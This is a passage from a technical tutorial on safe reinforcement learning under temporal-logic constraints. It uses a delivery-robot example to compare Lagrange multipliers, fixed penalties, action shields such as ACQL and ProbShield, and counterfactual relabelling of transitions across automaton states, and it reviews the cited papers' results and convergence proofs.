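The multiplier update makes the agent alternate between the two policies. When λ is below 5, the violation rate exceeds the budget by 0.1 and λ rises; when λ is above 5, the rate is 0.1 under the budget and λ falls equally fast. Over many updates, the policies average a reward of 9.5 and a cost of 0.1, which is exactly the constrained optimum. But when training stops, the agent is left with one of the two policies, not their average.

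One remedy is to keep both policies and draw one at random before each delivery. If one policy's cost c₁ is below the budget d and the other's cost c₂ is above it, the riskier policy should be drawn with probability (d − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁), here 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, prove that a mixture of two stationary policies, which follow the same rule at every step, always suffices in a related problem where the objective and the constraint are both probabilities that a run has some temporal property. In their example, a safe action reaches a target half the time, and a second action reaches it more often but ends in an unsafe state with probability 0.4. If 90% of runs must be safe, the best policy takes the second action a quarter of the time.

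A policy that chooses at random may draw once and then keep that choice forever. If each robot in a fleet drew once, when installed, half the robots would ruin a carpet in one of every five deliveries. Drawing again before each delivery gives the same average without that difference between robots.

Another remedy is a soft policy, which chooses actions with similar scores about equally often. If the wet robot takes the carpet with probability 1/(1 + e^(λ − 5)), this probability changes smoothly with λ and equals one half at λ = 5. With this policy, the dry robot also takes the mat in about 0.7% of cases, and the reward drops from 9.5 to 9.47.

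Suppose the agent adjusts the wet robot's carpet probability x₁ and the multiplier λ by small gradient steps. While x₁ is above one half, λ rises. Once λ is above 5, x₁ falls, and when x₁ drops below one half, λ falls too. In the simplest version of this scheme, x₁ and λ circle the optimum instead of settling there, so the agent still has to average over updates even though it can randomise.

The published test of PPO-LTL in a simulated world of coloured zones provides little evidence about how well a multiplier works, because the multipliers stayed close to zero. Zhang and colleagues report values of 0.0048 and 0.0018 for two versions of PPO-LTL, and 0.00 for a standard PPO with a multiplier. A multiplier of zero leaves the reward as the only objective, yet this last method earned a reward of 23.2, compared with 18.0 for plain PPO. With three random seeds per method, differences of that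 size evidently arise without any penalty on violations. Plain PPO also hit the walls least often, at 3.7%, compared with 4.3% and 4.7% for the two versions of PPO-LTL.

### A fixed penalty

Some methods skip step 7 and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at each violation. The robot then behaves as it does at a constant λ. A penalty of 4 produces the reckless policy, and a penalty of 6 produces the cautious one. A greedy policy cannot earn 9.5 within the budget under any fixed penalty.

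A fixed penalty also does not adjust to meet the budget. If the puddle grew so that the robot got wet in half of its deliveries, the policy with a penalty of 4 would break the rule half the time, and training would not correct this. To meet a limit, the designer has to train with several penalties and measure the violations each time. Quint and colleagues test five penalties between 0 and 0.01 in the Atari games, without a target violation rate. In their Safety Gym tests, where simulated robots move among hazards, they use a multiplier and a cost limit of 25.

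Ending the episode at a violation also penalizes the agent, because it loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. The size of this penalty depends on when the violation happens. For the robot it is zero, because the delivery ends at the carpet anyway.

A fixed penalty is right when the designer knows how bad the harm is. If having to clean a carpet is as bad for the operator as losing 3 points, the wet robot should cross the carpet and accept a 3-point penalty. A budget suits cases where the designer can say how often a violation is acceptable but not how bad each one is.

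### Blocking risky actions

The critic can also filter out actions before the policy chooses. Suppose it blocks every action with a risk above 0.1. The carpet has a risk of 1 for the wet robot and 0 for the dry robot, so the filter blocks it only for the wet robot. The policy then earns a reward of 9 with no violations, but forgoes half a point of reward.

This happens because the filter applies the budget's number in every product state, including those where the robot is already wet. The budget itself limits the risk of a whole delivery, seen from the start, where the wheels are wet only a fifth of the time. Raising the threshold does not help, since any threshold below 1 gives 9 and a threshold of 1 gives 10. But a state-by-state limit is not always stricter, because risks that each pass the filter can add up, as the two shortcuts in the previous section did.

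For rules that allow no violations, Quint and colleagues use a filter without a critic. Before an action is executed, the filter advances a copy of the automaton with the events the action would produce. If the copy enters violation, the filter tries the next-best action. This is enough for the robot at the fork because the mat is always available, but the check would come too late in a building where every route out of the fork crossed carpet.

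A filter also changes what the reward critic should learn. Suppose the wet robot's policy proposes the carpet, and a shield replaces it with the mat. Recovery RL records the proposed action as if the agent had executed it, so "carpet" receives the mat's reward of 5. The critic then values both actions equally, so its values don't train the policy to stop proposing the carpet. Goodall and Belardinelli instead update the rejected action towards a value of 0 and credit the reward to the executed action, so the critic learns a value of 0 for the carpet and 5 for the mat.

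This correction requires nonnegative rewards. If every route had a negative reward, the blocked action's value of 0 would be the highest, and the policy would keep proposing it. In MediaStreaming, one of the test environments, the average return is about −21, so the correction may have the wrong sign there unless the rewards are shifted first.

A filter can reach the budgeted optimum if it distributes the risk over possible next states instead of using one threshold. From the start, the robot could reserve a risk of 0.5 for the wet branch and 0 for the dry one, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. At the fork, the wet robot could take the carpet half the time and earn 9.5 on average. ProbShield distributes risk this way and, according to Goodall and Belardinelli, preserves optimality under the overall limit. But the agent has to choose risk allowances as well as actions, which makes learning harder.

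They compared ProbShield with a version of their own shield in four environments, giving both methods the true transition probabilities. Their shield earned more reward in all four. In a grid world with coloured bombs, for example, it earned 26.3 against ProbShield's 19.0 and also had the higher safety probability. In MediaStreaming, however, it followed the safety rule in only 95.1% of runs, slightly under the required 96%, while ProbShield reached 99.0%. A method that allows the best policy in principle can therefore earn less reward after a realistic amount of training.

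### ACQL from automaton to action

ACQL combines an action filter with goals taken from the same automaton. Manganaris and colleagues start from a task in temporal logic that states both what the robot must reach and what it must avoid. A standard program translates the task into an automaton with accepting states, which stand for success. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the automaton states from which success is no longer reachable. These are the violation states.
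2. For each other state, it collects the conditions on transitions into violation and negates them. The result is the safety condition for that state.
3. It reads the subgoals from the remaining transitions that leave the state.
4. It trains a reward critic and a safety critic on the environment state, the current subgoals and the automaton state.
5. Among the actions with a safety value above 0, it takes the one with the highest reward value. If no action passes, it takes the one with the highest safety value.

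For the robot, q0 has no transition into violation, so its safety condition always holds. In q1 the condition is "not on carpet". The violation state q2 has the same condition because the automaton enters q2 on the same step as the robot enters the carpet, and without a condition there, the negative margin would never appear. The carpet stays in place, but the constraint applies only from when the robot reaches the puddle until it reaches the mat.

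Step 3 relies on the designer to mark which events are goals. Without those marks, every transition out of a state would count as possible progress unless it led to violation, and for q0 that would include "water". Manganaris and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the marked events.

The ACQL paper describes the safety critic as a classifier, because the policy uses only the sign of its output. The output lies between −1 and 1, and the training target is the worst future margin. ACQL trains two networks for each critic and uses the lower value to guard against overestimates. When the robot is wet, the filter accepts the mat and rejects the carpet, so ACQL earns 9.

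The filter does not make training safe. One action in ten during training is random and bypasses both critics.

ACQL also uses hindsight experience replay, which treats the place where an attempt ended as if it had been the goal. For each stored run, it replaces the first subgoal with the final position and sets the reward to 1 on steps near that position and 0 elsewhere. This relabelling leaves the automaton states unchanged, so the reward critic can learn from a delivery with dry wheels how to reach another place, but not what would have happened with wet wheels.

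Manganaris and colleagues tested the method on a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot called Ant. Obstacles existed only in the task description, so the robots could pass through them. They trained each policy for 5 million steps, using five random seeds, and then did 16 test runs of 1,000 steps per seed. Two of the five tasks had goals but no obstacles. The table shows success rates on the other three, alongside the best result from either of two earlier methods on any robot.

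| Task | ACQL, point mass | ACQL, quadcopter | ACQL, Ant | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, always avoid a region | 100% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 2.5% |
| Loop between two goals, always avoid a region | 62.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 0% |

The 60% is a mean over five seeds with a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which is possible only if three seeds succeeded in every run and two in none.

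One of the earlier methods, the Logical Options Framework, learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 points for every unsafe step. It succeeded in 76% to 100% of runs on the tasks without obstacles, but in at most 15% on the tasks with obstacles. This is fair evidence that a large penalty worked poorly in these environments. The other method uses a reward machine with shaped rewards and relabelling across automaton states, and it ends the episode at a violation. It mostly failed even on the tasks without obstacles, so its failures on the tasks with obstacles are weak evidence about how well it handles safety.

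Much of ACQL's advantage comes from goal relabelling. Without it, average success over the four non-looping tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. The same set of tests includes the previous section's comparison of safety targets. In that comparison, the unchanged method had a success rate of 75.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the two non-looping safety tasks average 87.5%.

Manganaris and colleagues left out standard constrained methods because these do not apply directly to temporal-logic tasks. Their experiments therefore do not show whether a filter is better than a multiplier when both use the same product states. They also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to visit three points in a cabinet without touching the wall or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then ran it on a real arm in a cabinet with the same geometry.

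### What the convergence theorems cover

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that their task values converge to the best values available under step-wise risk limits, and that the final shielded policy meets the overall safety limit. This does not solve the budgeted problem. For the robot, the step-wise limits must add up to at most 0.1, so each one forbids the carpet when wet, and the theorem guarantees convergence to 9, not 9.5.

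The theorem assumes that rewards are non-negative and that an action's eventual risk shows up within a fixed number of steps. Its fixed point is well defined if the limit is the same at every step, as when the risk is split evenly across steps. If the limit varies over time, an action may be allowed in a product state early in the episode but forbidden in the same state later, which a table without a time index cannot represent. The running budget used in practice varies in this way.

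When the transition probabilities are unknown, the proof also requires the agent to try every action in every product state infinitely often. This includes driving onto the carpet with wet wheels, so an agent that meets the requirement never entirely stops breaking the rule during training.

Manganaris and colleagues claim that ACQL converges to the best policy that avoids all violations, provided the numbers of states and actions are finite. The proof assumes that the safety critic learns fastest, the reward critic learns more slowly, and the safety discount γ_c approaches 1 slowest of all. It treats the set of allowed actions as fixed while the reward critic learns, although that set depends on the safety critic, which depends on the policy. The experiments also cap γ_c at 0.98 rather than letting it approach 1. At 0.98, the 68-step warning in the previous section's example falls to 34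 steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps.

The theorem for PPO-LTL does address the budgeted problem, but it leaves open whether the cost ever approaches the budget. Zhang and colleagues bound the average size of the multiplier's updates, divided by the step size. This quantity can never exceed the largest possible gap between cost and budget. Their bound adds little to this because it includes a term of the same order as that gap, and the term does not shrink with more training.

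Wagner and colleagues prove convergence under an overall probability limit. Their method estimates the transition probabilities from experience and solves a linear program for the best policy in the estimated model. For the robot, the program's variable could be y, the probability of arriving wet and then taking the carpet. Maximising 9 + 5y subject to y ≤ 0.1 and y ≤ 0.2 would give the optimum of 9.5 directly, without a multiplier that jumps. Their theorem concerns the probability of completing a task, not a total reward, and it holds only in the limit of unlimited experience. They note that no guarantee after a finite number of steps is possible for their general class of tasks.

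## Relabelling each transition for every automaton state

An ordinary cost critic makes one update per transition, to the entry Q_c(s, q, a) for the state q that the automaton was in. It can therefore learn what happens when a wet robot drives onto carpet only if a wet robot does so. Relabelling, which most papers call counterfactual experience, also updates the critic for the other automaton states. Because the designer already knows the automaton, the agent can see that action a leads from s to s′ and work out how the automaton would have moved from each of those states.

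### One transition, several updates

Call an automaton state live if it is not a violation state. The delivery robot's live states are q0 (dry) and q1 (wet). For an undiscounted cost of 1 on entering violation, the agent runs the following procedure after each step:

```
observe the transition (s, a, s′)
σ ← L(s, a, s′)                        # label the transition once

for each live automaton state q:
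    q′ ← δ(q, σ)
    if q′ is a violation state:
        y[q] ← 1                       # full cost, no bootstrapping
    else if the episode ends at s′:
        y[q] ← 0
    else:
        draw a′ from π(· | s′, q′)
        y[q] ← Q_c(s′, q′, a′)

for each live automaton state q:
    Q_c(s, q, a) ← Q_c(s, q, a) + α · (y[q] − Q_c(s, q, a))
```

The agent computes the label once, which saves time if labelling means running an image classifier. For each q, it then needs only one lookup in the automaton's transition table and one update.

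When a transition enters a violation state, the target is exactly 1. Bootstrapping would add the critic's own estimate for that next state. No update in this procedure corrects that estimate, and in a neural network it would rarely be 0.

The agent has to draw the next action a′ separately for each q′. Suppose the robot crosses the bare floor with dry wheels, reaches the fork and takes the carpet. When the agent relabels the step to the fork for wet wheels, it should use the next action the policy picks at (fork, q1), which may well be the mat. If the agent reused "carpet" from the real episode, it would estimate the risk of a policy that ignores whether the wheels are wet.

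The procedure computes all the targets before it changes any entry. This order matters only when s′ = s, for example when the robot bumps into a wall and stays put, because updating the entry for one automaton state could then change the target for the next.

The real automaton still advances from its actual state, and the policy acts on that state. Relabelling keeps transitions useful after a real violation. If a robot ruins a carpet at step 10 of a 1,000-step episode, an ordinary critic learns nothing more about live states from that episode. With relabelling, the other 990 steps still update the critic's values for q0 and q1.

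### A thousand deliveries without a violation

A robot that takes the carpet when its wheels are dry and the mat when they are wet never breaks the rule, so every cost it observes is 0. In 1,000 deliveries, it arrives at the fork with wet wheels about 200 times and with dry wheels about 800 times. The table shows how many updates each entry at the fork receives.

| Entry | Ordinary updates | Updates with relabelling | Correct value |
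|---|---|---|---|
| dry, carpet | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| dry, mat | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| wet, carpet | 0 | 800 | 1 |
| wet, mat | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The ordinary critic never updates its entry for taking the carpet with wet wheels, so the entry stays at 0, where an undiscounted critic has to start. The most dangerous action on the floor therefore looks as safe as taking the mat. Relabelling turns the 800 dry crossings into examples of a violation. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate passes 0.9 after 22 of these examples, which takes about 28 deliveries.

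The reward critic can use the same relabelled transitions, since the carpet route gives a reward of 10 whether or not the wheels are wet. The agent then knows the reward and risk of each route and how often it arrives wet. From these it can work out that a wet robot may take the carpet route half the time under a budget of 0.1, so it could find the policy that earns 9.5 before ruining any carpet.

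Only the critics should receive relabelled transitions. The multiplier λ depends on the violation rate in real deliveries, which here is 0. If the agent also counted relabelled violations, it would find 800 in 1,000 deliveries and raise λ. Those violations come from dry crossings, and a dry robot takes the carpet at any λ, so the count would not fall and λ would rise without limit.

Each delivery has three transitions, so 1,000 deliveries produce 3,000 updates ordinarily and 6,000 with relabelling. Of the additional 3,000, only the 1,000 at the fork update product states that can occur. The other 2,000 update impossible combinations, such as a dry robot in the puddle. In a table, these updates take extra time but are otherwise harmless.

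Relabelling also requires data from carpet crossings. If the robot took the mat in all 1,000 deliveries, it would have no crossings to relabel, and its estimate for wet wheels on carpet would still be 0.

### Why the relabelled transitions are valid

A relabelled transition is a valid sample if it has the same probabilities as a real transition from the same product state. Suppose the agent took action a at s with the automaton in some state, and let q be any live state and π any fixed policy.

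1. The environment draws s′ from p(s′ | s, a). This distribution does not depend on the automaton state, so s′ has the same distribution as if the automaton had been in q. The real automaton state may have influenced the choice of a, but the entry Q_c(s, q, a) takes a as given.
2. The next automaton state q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)) is a fixed function of q and the observed transition. The pair (s′, q′) therefore has exactly the product's transition probabilities from (s, q) under a.
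3. The cost follows from q and q′, so the agent calculates it exactly.
4. The agent draws a′ from π(· | s′, q′), as it would have done in a real episode.

The expected target is thus the same as for a real transition from (s, q), so relabelling changes how often each entry is updated but not the fixed points of the expected update.

The argument also holds when transitions are random. Suppose the robot misses the carpet in 30% of its attempts and finishes on bare floor instead. Of 800 dry attempts, about 560 reach the carpet. Relabelling the attempts for wet wheels turns these 560 into violations, so the estimated risk is 0.7. This is correct for a wet robot, provided wet wheels skid no more often than dry ones.

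All copies of a transition share the same next state s′, so they are not independent samples. Together they give the agent no more information about the environment than one copy would, and an unlucky run of next states will distort the estimates for several automaton states at once. This does not prevent convergence, because the errors in each entry still average out over time.

The idea comes from reward machines, which are automata that output rewards. In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them from every transition. Their later method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), keeps a single Q-function that takes the machine state as an input. From each real transition, it generates one synthetic transition per machine state and passes them all to an off-policy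 algorithm. When Q-values are stored in tables, the two methods make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM needs a separate network for each machine state, while CRM only adds the synthetic transitions to the replay buffer, the store of past transitions the algorithm trains on.

In the paper's example, an office robot must fetch coffee and then deliver it. If the robot enters the office without coffee, an ordinary learner learns only that going there doesn't help it find coffee. CRM also relabels the visit as if the robot had been carrying coffee, so it learns the way to the office before it has found the coffee machine. For a safety rule, the relabelled event is a violation rather than a success, and it is better if the agent doesn't experience it directly.

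Theorem 4.1 in the same paper states that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The one-sentence proof is that each synthetic transition still has probability p(s′ | s, a), so Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof for Q-learning applies directly.

The wording does not specify whether "state" means an environment state or a product state. Environment states are enough, because each visit to (s, a) updates the entries for every machine state. Relabelling matters a good deal for safety because it lets dry crossings satisfy the visiting condition. Without it, the robot would have to keep driving onto carpet with wet wheels for as long as it learns.

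Relabelling can replace a dangerous trial only if the same environment transition is harmless from some other automaton state that the agent can be in at that place. The automaton for a rule like "never enter this room" has a single live state, from which entering the room is always a violation, so relabelling adds nothing. Relabelling is far more useful for deadline rules. Suppose a robot has ten steps to reach a mat after driving through a puddle, and the automaton counts them down. With one step left, any step that does not end on a mat is a violation, so almost every transition gives an example of one. Further updates pass the estimated risk back to states with two steps left, then three, and so on, so the agent can learn the risk at every stage of the countdown from deliveries that never came close to the deadline.

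### Convergence when there is a budget

Theorem 4.1 covers a single reward, so it does not directly give the constrained optimum. With λ fixed, however, r − λc is an ordinary reward on the product, and the theorem guarantees that CRM converges to the reckless policy at λ = 4 and to the cautious one at λ = 6. The probabilities for mixing the two policies have to come from their measured costs.

The convergence proof does not cover an agent that adjusts λ while it learns. Each change in λ changes the reward, and so changes the target for the Q-values. A proof for that case would at least need λ to change much more slowly than the critics. Relabelling does not remove this requirement, but it can make it easier to meet because it keeps the cost estimates up to date for actions that the current policy avoids. Those estimates are then available if λ falls and the policy starts to favour those actions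 again.

The cost critic in the procedure above also differs from CRM in that its target uses the current policy's next action, while Q-learning uses the best one. For a fixed policy and γ below 1, the expected update is still a contraction with a single fixed point, and the same kind of proof applies. Without discounting, relabelling preserves all the fixed points, including the wrong ones, so in general the table still has to start at 0. The delivery robot example doesn't have this problem because all its episodes end after three steps.

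A method can also learn a suboptimal policy from valid samples if it optimises the wrong objective. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a hierarchical method, HRM, that uses the same relabelled transitions to train a separate policy for each move between machine states. Each policy is trained to complete its move as soon as possible, so the office robot may walk to the nearest coffee machine even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. HRM can converge to such a policy even with tabular learning and unlimited data, whereas CRM with Q-learning cannot.

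### Whole episodes and counters

Later work extended relabelling to other automata and learning algorithms. Voloshin and colleagues use it for temporal-logic tasks, where the automaton sometimes lets the agent jump to a new automaton state without moving in the environment. Their method adds these jumps as extra synthetic transitions. A safety automaton is deterministic and has no jumps, so for safety rules the Q-learning version of their method generates the same transitions as CRM.

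They describe CRM as a special case of their method that is limited to finite tasks and discrete actions. The limit to discrete actions seems wrong, since Toro Icarte and colleagues also combine CRM with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, often need the total future reward from each step, so isolated transitions are not enough. For these methods, Voloshin and colleagues relabel whole episodes. They pretend that the automaton began the episode in a different state, and then run it forward over the recorded events. The two kinds of relabelling can produce different data:

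- **A dry crossing.** The robot goes from the start over bare floor to the fork and then takes the carpet. If the automaton had started in q1, the robot would have been wet throughout, and the episode would end in a violation. Both kinds of relabelling produce this example.
- **A wet detour.** The robot goes through the puddle to the fork and then takes the mat. The puddle puts the automaton in q1 whichever live state it started in, so the whole-episode version has nothing new to add at the fork. The one-step version also produces a dry robot that takes the mat.

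Relabelling whole episodes thus stops yielding new examples once an event has put all the live copies of the automaton in the same state. It can also pair states with actions that the current policy never takes there, as when the wet robot in the relabelled crossing drives onto carpet. Policy-gradient methods normally assume that the actions came from the policy being trained, so they need a correction for such episodes. The one-step cost critic needs no correction because it takes the first action as given and samples the next one from the current policy.

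*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) adds relabelling to a product of the environment state, the automaton state and a counter of visits to the automaton's accepting states, up to a fixed maximum. Shao and Kwiatkowska call the technique counterfactual imagining and state that it keeps the optimal policy. The same reasoning as before supports this, since the counter, like the automaton, follows a known rule and does not influence the environment.

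Counters can extend relabelling to rules that are not regular, such as "never drop off more parcels than you have picked up". In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) add counters to a reward machine and argue that counterfactual reasoning can improve the sample efficiency of any off-policy algorithm. The relabelled transitions are valid for the same reason as before, but there can be many more of them. In an episode of at most H steps, a counter can reach H times its largest increment. A robot that picks up at most one parcel per step in a 200-step episode has 201 possible counts, and relabelling for all of them multiplies the updates per step by about 200.

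### Updating reward and cost together

A constrained agent needs two values for each action, one for reward and one for cost. *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a machine that outputs a vector of rewards, one per objective. The machine combines several ordinary reward machines that run in parallel, so each joint state is a tuple of their states. For every environment transition, the method generates one synthetic transition per non-terminal joint state, each with the whole reward vector. If the first entry of the vector is the task reward and the second is minus the cost, one relabelled transition updates both values.

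Their learning algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, doesn't combine the objectives into one number. It stores a set of possible return vectors for each action and discards any vector that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The planning version, which knows the transition probabilities, would work like this for the delivery robot:

1. At the fork with dry wheels, the carpet gives (10, 0) and the mat gives (5, 0). The carpet dominates, so only (10, 0) remains.
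2. At the fork with wet wheels, the carpet gives (10, −1) and the mat gives (5, 0). Neither dominates the other, so both remain.
3. At the start, the robot gets wet with probability 0.2. Weighting the vectors accordingly gives (10, −0.2) and (9, 0).

These are the reckless policy and the cautious one, whose even mixture is the constrained optimum.

Aronis and colleagues look for all the worthwhile trade-offs without imposing a budget, so their method would need some changes for a constrained agent. Their joint machine ends the episode as soon as any component machine ends, so a terminal violation state would cut off all later task rewards. In some of their tests, they replace a terminal state with one that gives no further reward but lets the episode continue, and a violation state should work the same way. A robot that has ruined a carpet can then still earn rewards, so the reward critic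 needs updates in violation states too. Its loop must run over all automaton states, while the cost critic's loop needs only the live ones.

They also apply the same discount factor, below 1, to every objective. A budget on the probability of a violation needs an undiscounted cost, so the two critics would need separate discount factors.

A third difference concerns memory. Aronis and colleagues note that a good trade-off may require actions that depend on the full history of product states. This is because their algorithm looks for deterministic policies. By Altman's result, a constrained agent that can choose actions at random needs only the current product state.

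When the task has its own reward machine, the joint machine can be large. For example, a task with 5 machine states and a safety rule with 22 automaton states can produce up to 110 joint states. The cost critic needs both the task state and the safety state because the policy may behave differently at different stages of the task, which changes the risk. Aronis and colleagues reduce the number of joint states by constructing only those reachable from the start. Even so, they report that relabelling takes substantially more computing time, and they suggest running the updates in parallel.

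### How much experience relabelling can save

Unlike the general bounds for constrained learning, the one that Goodall and Belardinelli prove for their model-based variant has no factor |Q|. The agent estimates p(s′ | s, a) by counting transitions, and calculates the risk of each action in the product from these estimates. It is enough to visit each pair (s, a) of environment state and action about

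(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|S||A|/δ)

times, up to a constant. Here H is the number of steps the calculation looks ahead, ε′ is the allowed error in the risk, and δ is the probability that the estimates turn out worse than promised. The proof has three parts:

1. With |S|/p² · log(|S||A|/δ) visits to every pair, all the estimated next-state distributions are within p of the true ones, with probability at least 1 − δ.
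2. Errors add up at most linearly along a path. Setting p = ε′/H therefore keeps the error in the H-step risk to about ε′.
3. The automaton is known and deterministic, so moving from environment paths to product paths adds no error.

To be on the safe side, the shield then allows an action only if its estimated risk is at least ε′ below the threshold.

The bound is more useful for comparing learners than for estimating how many visits are needed. For the grid world with the 22-state bomb rule, a look-ahead of ten steps, an allowed error of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives over two billion visits to each pair of cell and action. Much of this is slack, partly because the factor |S| allows for a move to any of the 225 cells, although a move can usually reach only a few neighbours. But a learner that estimated a separate distribution for each product state would need at least as many visits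 for each action in each product state, or at least 22 times as many in total.

The theorem covers estimated models rather than Q-learning, but it extends to relabelling if the agent keeps its data. Suppose the agent stops exploring and replays its stored transitions, relabelled for every live automaton state, until the table stops changing. For each entry (s, q, a), the average target then weights each next state by the fraction of times it followed (s, a) in the data, which is exactly its probability in the estimated model. With the same look-ahead and policy, the table therefore converges to the risks that the model-based method would calculate, and the same number of visits is enough. The guarantee does not extend to an agent that uses each transition once and then discards it, because its table also depends on the learning rate and the order of the updates.

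The factor |Q| compares the requirements for the whole table. For a single entry, the saving can be smaller or much larger. An ordinary critic updates Q_c(s, q, a) only when the agent takes a at s with the automaton in q, whereas relabelling updates it every time the agent takes a at s. The number of updates therefore rises by a factor of

1 / P(q | s, a)

where P(q | s, a) is the share of those visits in which the automaton really was in q. If the robot picks its route at random, a fifth of its carpet crossings are wet, and relabelling gives five times as many updates for the wet crossing. If it takes the carpet in only 1% of wet arrivals, 1,000 deliveries contain about 2 wet crossings and 800 dry ones, and the factor is about 400. The saving is largest for the violations that a careful policy hardly ever commits, where an ordinary critic has the least data.

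## When relabelled transitions mislead the critic

Relabelling gives the critic valid samples only if the environment would have behaved the same way with the automaton in another state. The delivery robot's floor meets this condition, but a real floor may not. Even valid samples cause errors if the agent uses them for more than one-step critic updates. A large automaton can also produce more samples than the agent can process.

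### Wet wheels that slip

Suppose the robot has a third route, a narrow strip of bare floor along the edge of the carpet. It always stays on the strip when its wheels are dry, but slides onto the carpet in 30% of attempts when they are wet, so the correct risk for a wet robot is 0.3. The agent records 800 dry passages and 100 wet ones, 30 of which end on the carpet. Relabelling adds the 800 dry passages to the wet robot's entry as safe examples. The average target is then 30/900, or about 0.03. A filter that blocks actions with a risk above 0.1 would let the wet robot take the strip.

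More data does not correct the estimate, because the robot keeps recording dry passages along with wet ones. To detect the problem, the designer can compare how often each next state followed the same action in q0 and in q1. Here the robot slid in 0 of 800 passages in q0 and 30 of 100 in q1, a difference too large to be chance. However, the comparison needs real visits in both automaton states, and a careful policy may never take a dangerous action in both.

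One remedy is to relabel only among automaton states that share the same dynamics. For example, if a rule gives the robot ten steps to reach a mat after it drives through a puddle, its wheels are wet throughout the countdown, so the countdown states can share transitions with each other but not with the dry state.

If the designer knows how the automaton state affects the environment, the agent can also correct for it. *Continuous-Time Reward Machines* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2025) does this for durations. In its model, each action takes a random time, and its rate β can depend on the machine state. For example, an ambulance may drive faster with its emergency lights on. The machine state does not affect where the action leads, so each relabelled copy keeps the observed next state but uses the rate for its own machine state. The agent then multiplies the value of the next state by β/(β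 + α), where α is the discount rate per unit of time.

Suppose a crossing takes one minute on average with dry wheels and two with wet wheels. At α = 0.1 per minute, the discount factors are 0.91 and 0.83. If the agent reused the dry factor for the wet copy, it would overvalue every reward after the crossing. When the rates are unknown, Falah and colleagues average measured times instead, which requires real visits and gives up part of the saving. The robot's cost critic would not need this correction, because an undiscounted cost does not depend on how long a step takes.

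The independence condition can also fail unnoticed. In LetterEnv, a test environment that Bester and colleagues use for their counting machines, the agent observes only its position and the letter there. One cell shows the letter A for a random number of visits and then changes to B. The letter in that cell therefore depends on the number of earlier visits, which is what the counter records. If the agent relabels a visit that found B as if the count were 0, it creates an event that should never occur.

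Their convergence proof assumes that the next state does not depend on the counter, so it does not cover LetterEnv as they describe it. Their agent learned the task anyway, probably because returning to that cell is the right move whichever letter is there. Such errors matter more for a budgeted agent, which must estimate the size of the risk as well as rank the actions.

### Resets and shields

An intervention can make the next state depend on the automaton even if the physics does not depend on it. Suppose an operator carries the robot back to the start whenever it drives onto the carpet with wet wheels. If the agent records this as a step from the fork to the start and relabels it as if the wheels were dry, the critic learns that a robot with dry wheels is also sent back. The agent should record the carpet as the next state and leave the operator's move out of the relabelled data.

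The end-of-episode signal causes a similar error. Many simulators stop at a violation and use the same signal for every kind of ending. If the agent copies that signal to the dry version of the transition, the critic treats the delivery as finished and leaves out any later risk. The algorithm of Toro Icarte and colleagues avoids this by checking each copy separately and ending it only if the environment state or the copy's own machine state is terminal.

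With a shield, the agent has to relabel transitions using the action the robot executed, not the one it proposed. Suppose a wet robot proposes the carpet 200 times and the shield always sends it over the mat. Recovery RL stores these trips under "carpet". Relabelled for dry wheels, they become trips in which a dry robot chose the carpet and earned only 5. Averaged with 800 real dry crossings, they lower the carpet's value for a dry robot from 10 to 9.

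The wet robot's cost entry is also wrong. The 200 shielded trips give targets of 0 and the 800 relabelled crossings give targets of 1, so the entry averages 0.8. The correct value is 0 with the shield and 1 without it.

Goodall and Belardinelli credit the executed action, and that transition is safe to relabel. But they also update the rejected action's value towards 0. An agent that relabels should apply this second update only to automaton states where the shield would have rejected the action. Otherwise the dry robot would learn to avoid the carpet as well.

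### Observations that reveal the automaton state

Suppose the robot's camera can see the wheels, so the environment state already shows whether they are wet. A dry crossing relabelled for q1 then combines an image of dry wheels with the automaton's wet state. The transition is still valid, but that combination never occurs. If the critic is a table, the update goes to an entry the agent will never use. The entry for taking the carpet with visibly wet wheels would receive no updates in the previous section's thousand deliveries, just as without relabelling. Adding wetness to the environment state therefore removes both the error on the slippery strip and the benefit of relabelling.

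If the cost values are stored in a table, impossible combinations of environment and automaton states cannot distort the other entries. A product state that can occur leads only to others that can occur, so its target never uses an impossible entry. In a neural network, all the values share parameters, so fitting the impossible ones uses up training time and capacity. If an automaton has 21 live countdown states and the observation includes the countdown clock, only one in 21 relabelled copies of a transition is possible, and about 95% of each training batch is wasted. The average training error may then fall while the error on real transitions stays high, so it helps to report the two separately.

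The agent can drop combinations of environment and automaton states that it knows are impossible. It can also hide redundant parts of the observation from the critic, such as a clock display that only repeats the automaton state. But it must keep an image of wet wheels if wetness changes how the wheels move.

Neither remedy can be applied to the recurrent network in the deep-learning version of Goodall and Belardinelli's method, because the network has no separate automaton state to replace.

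### Later actions from the wrong automaton state

A one-step target is safe because the agent draws the next action from the policy in the copy's own automaton state. Longer targets also include later recorded actions, which the agent chose for the real automaton state.

For example, add a doorway just before the fork, and let the robot take the carpet when dry and the mat when wet. The correct risk at (doorway, q1) is 0. Now a dry robot drives from the doorway to the fork and onto the carpet, and the agent relabels the trip for wet wheels:

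- **One-step target.** The agent looks up the policy's action at (fork, q1), which is the mat. The target is 0.
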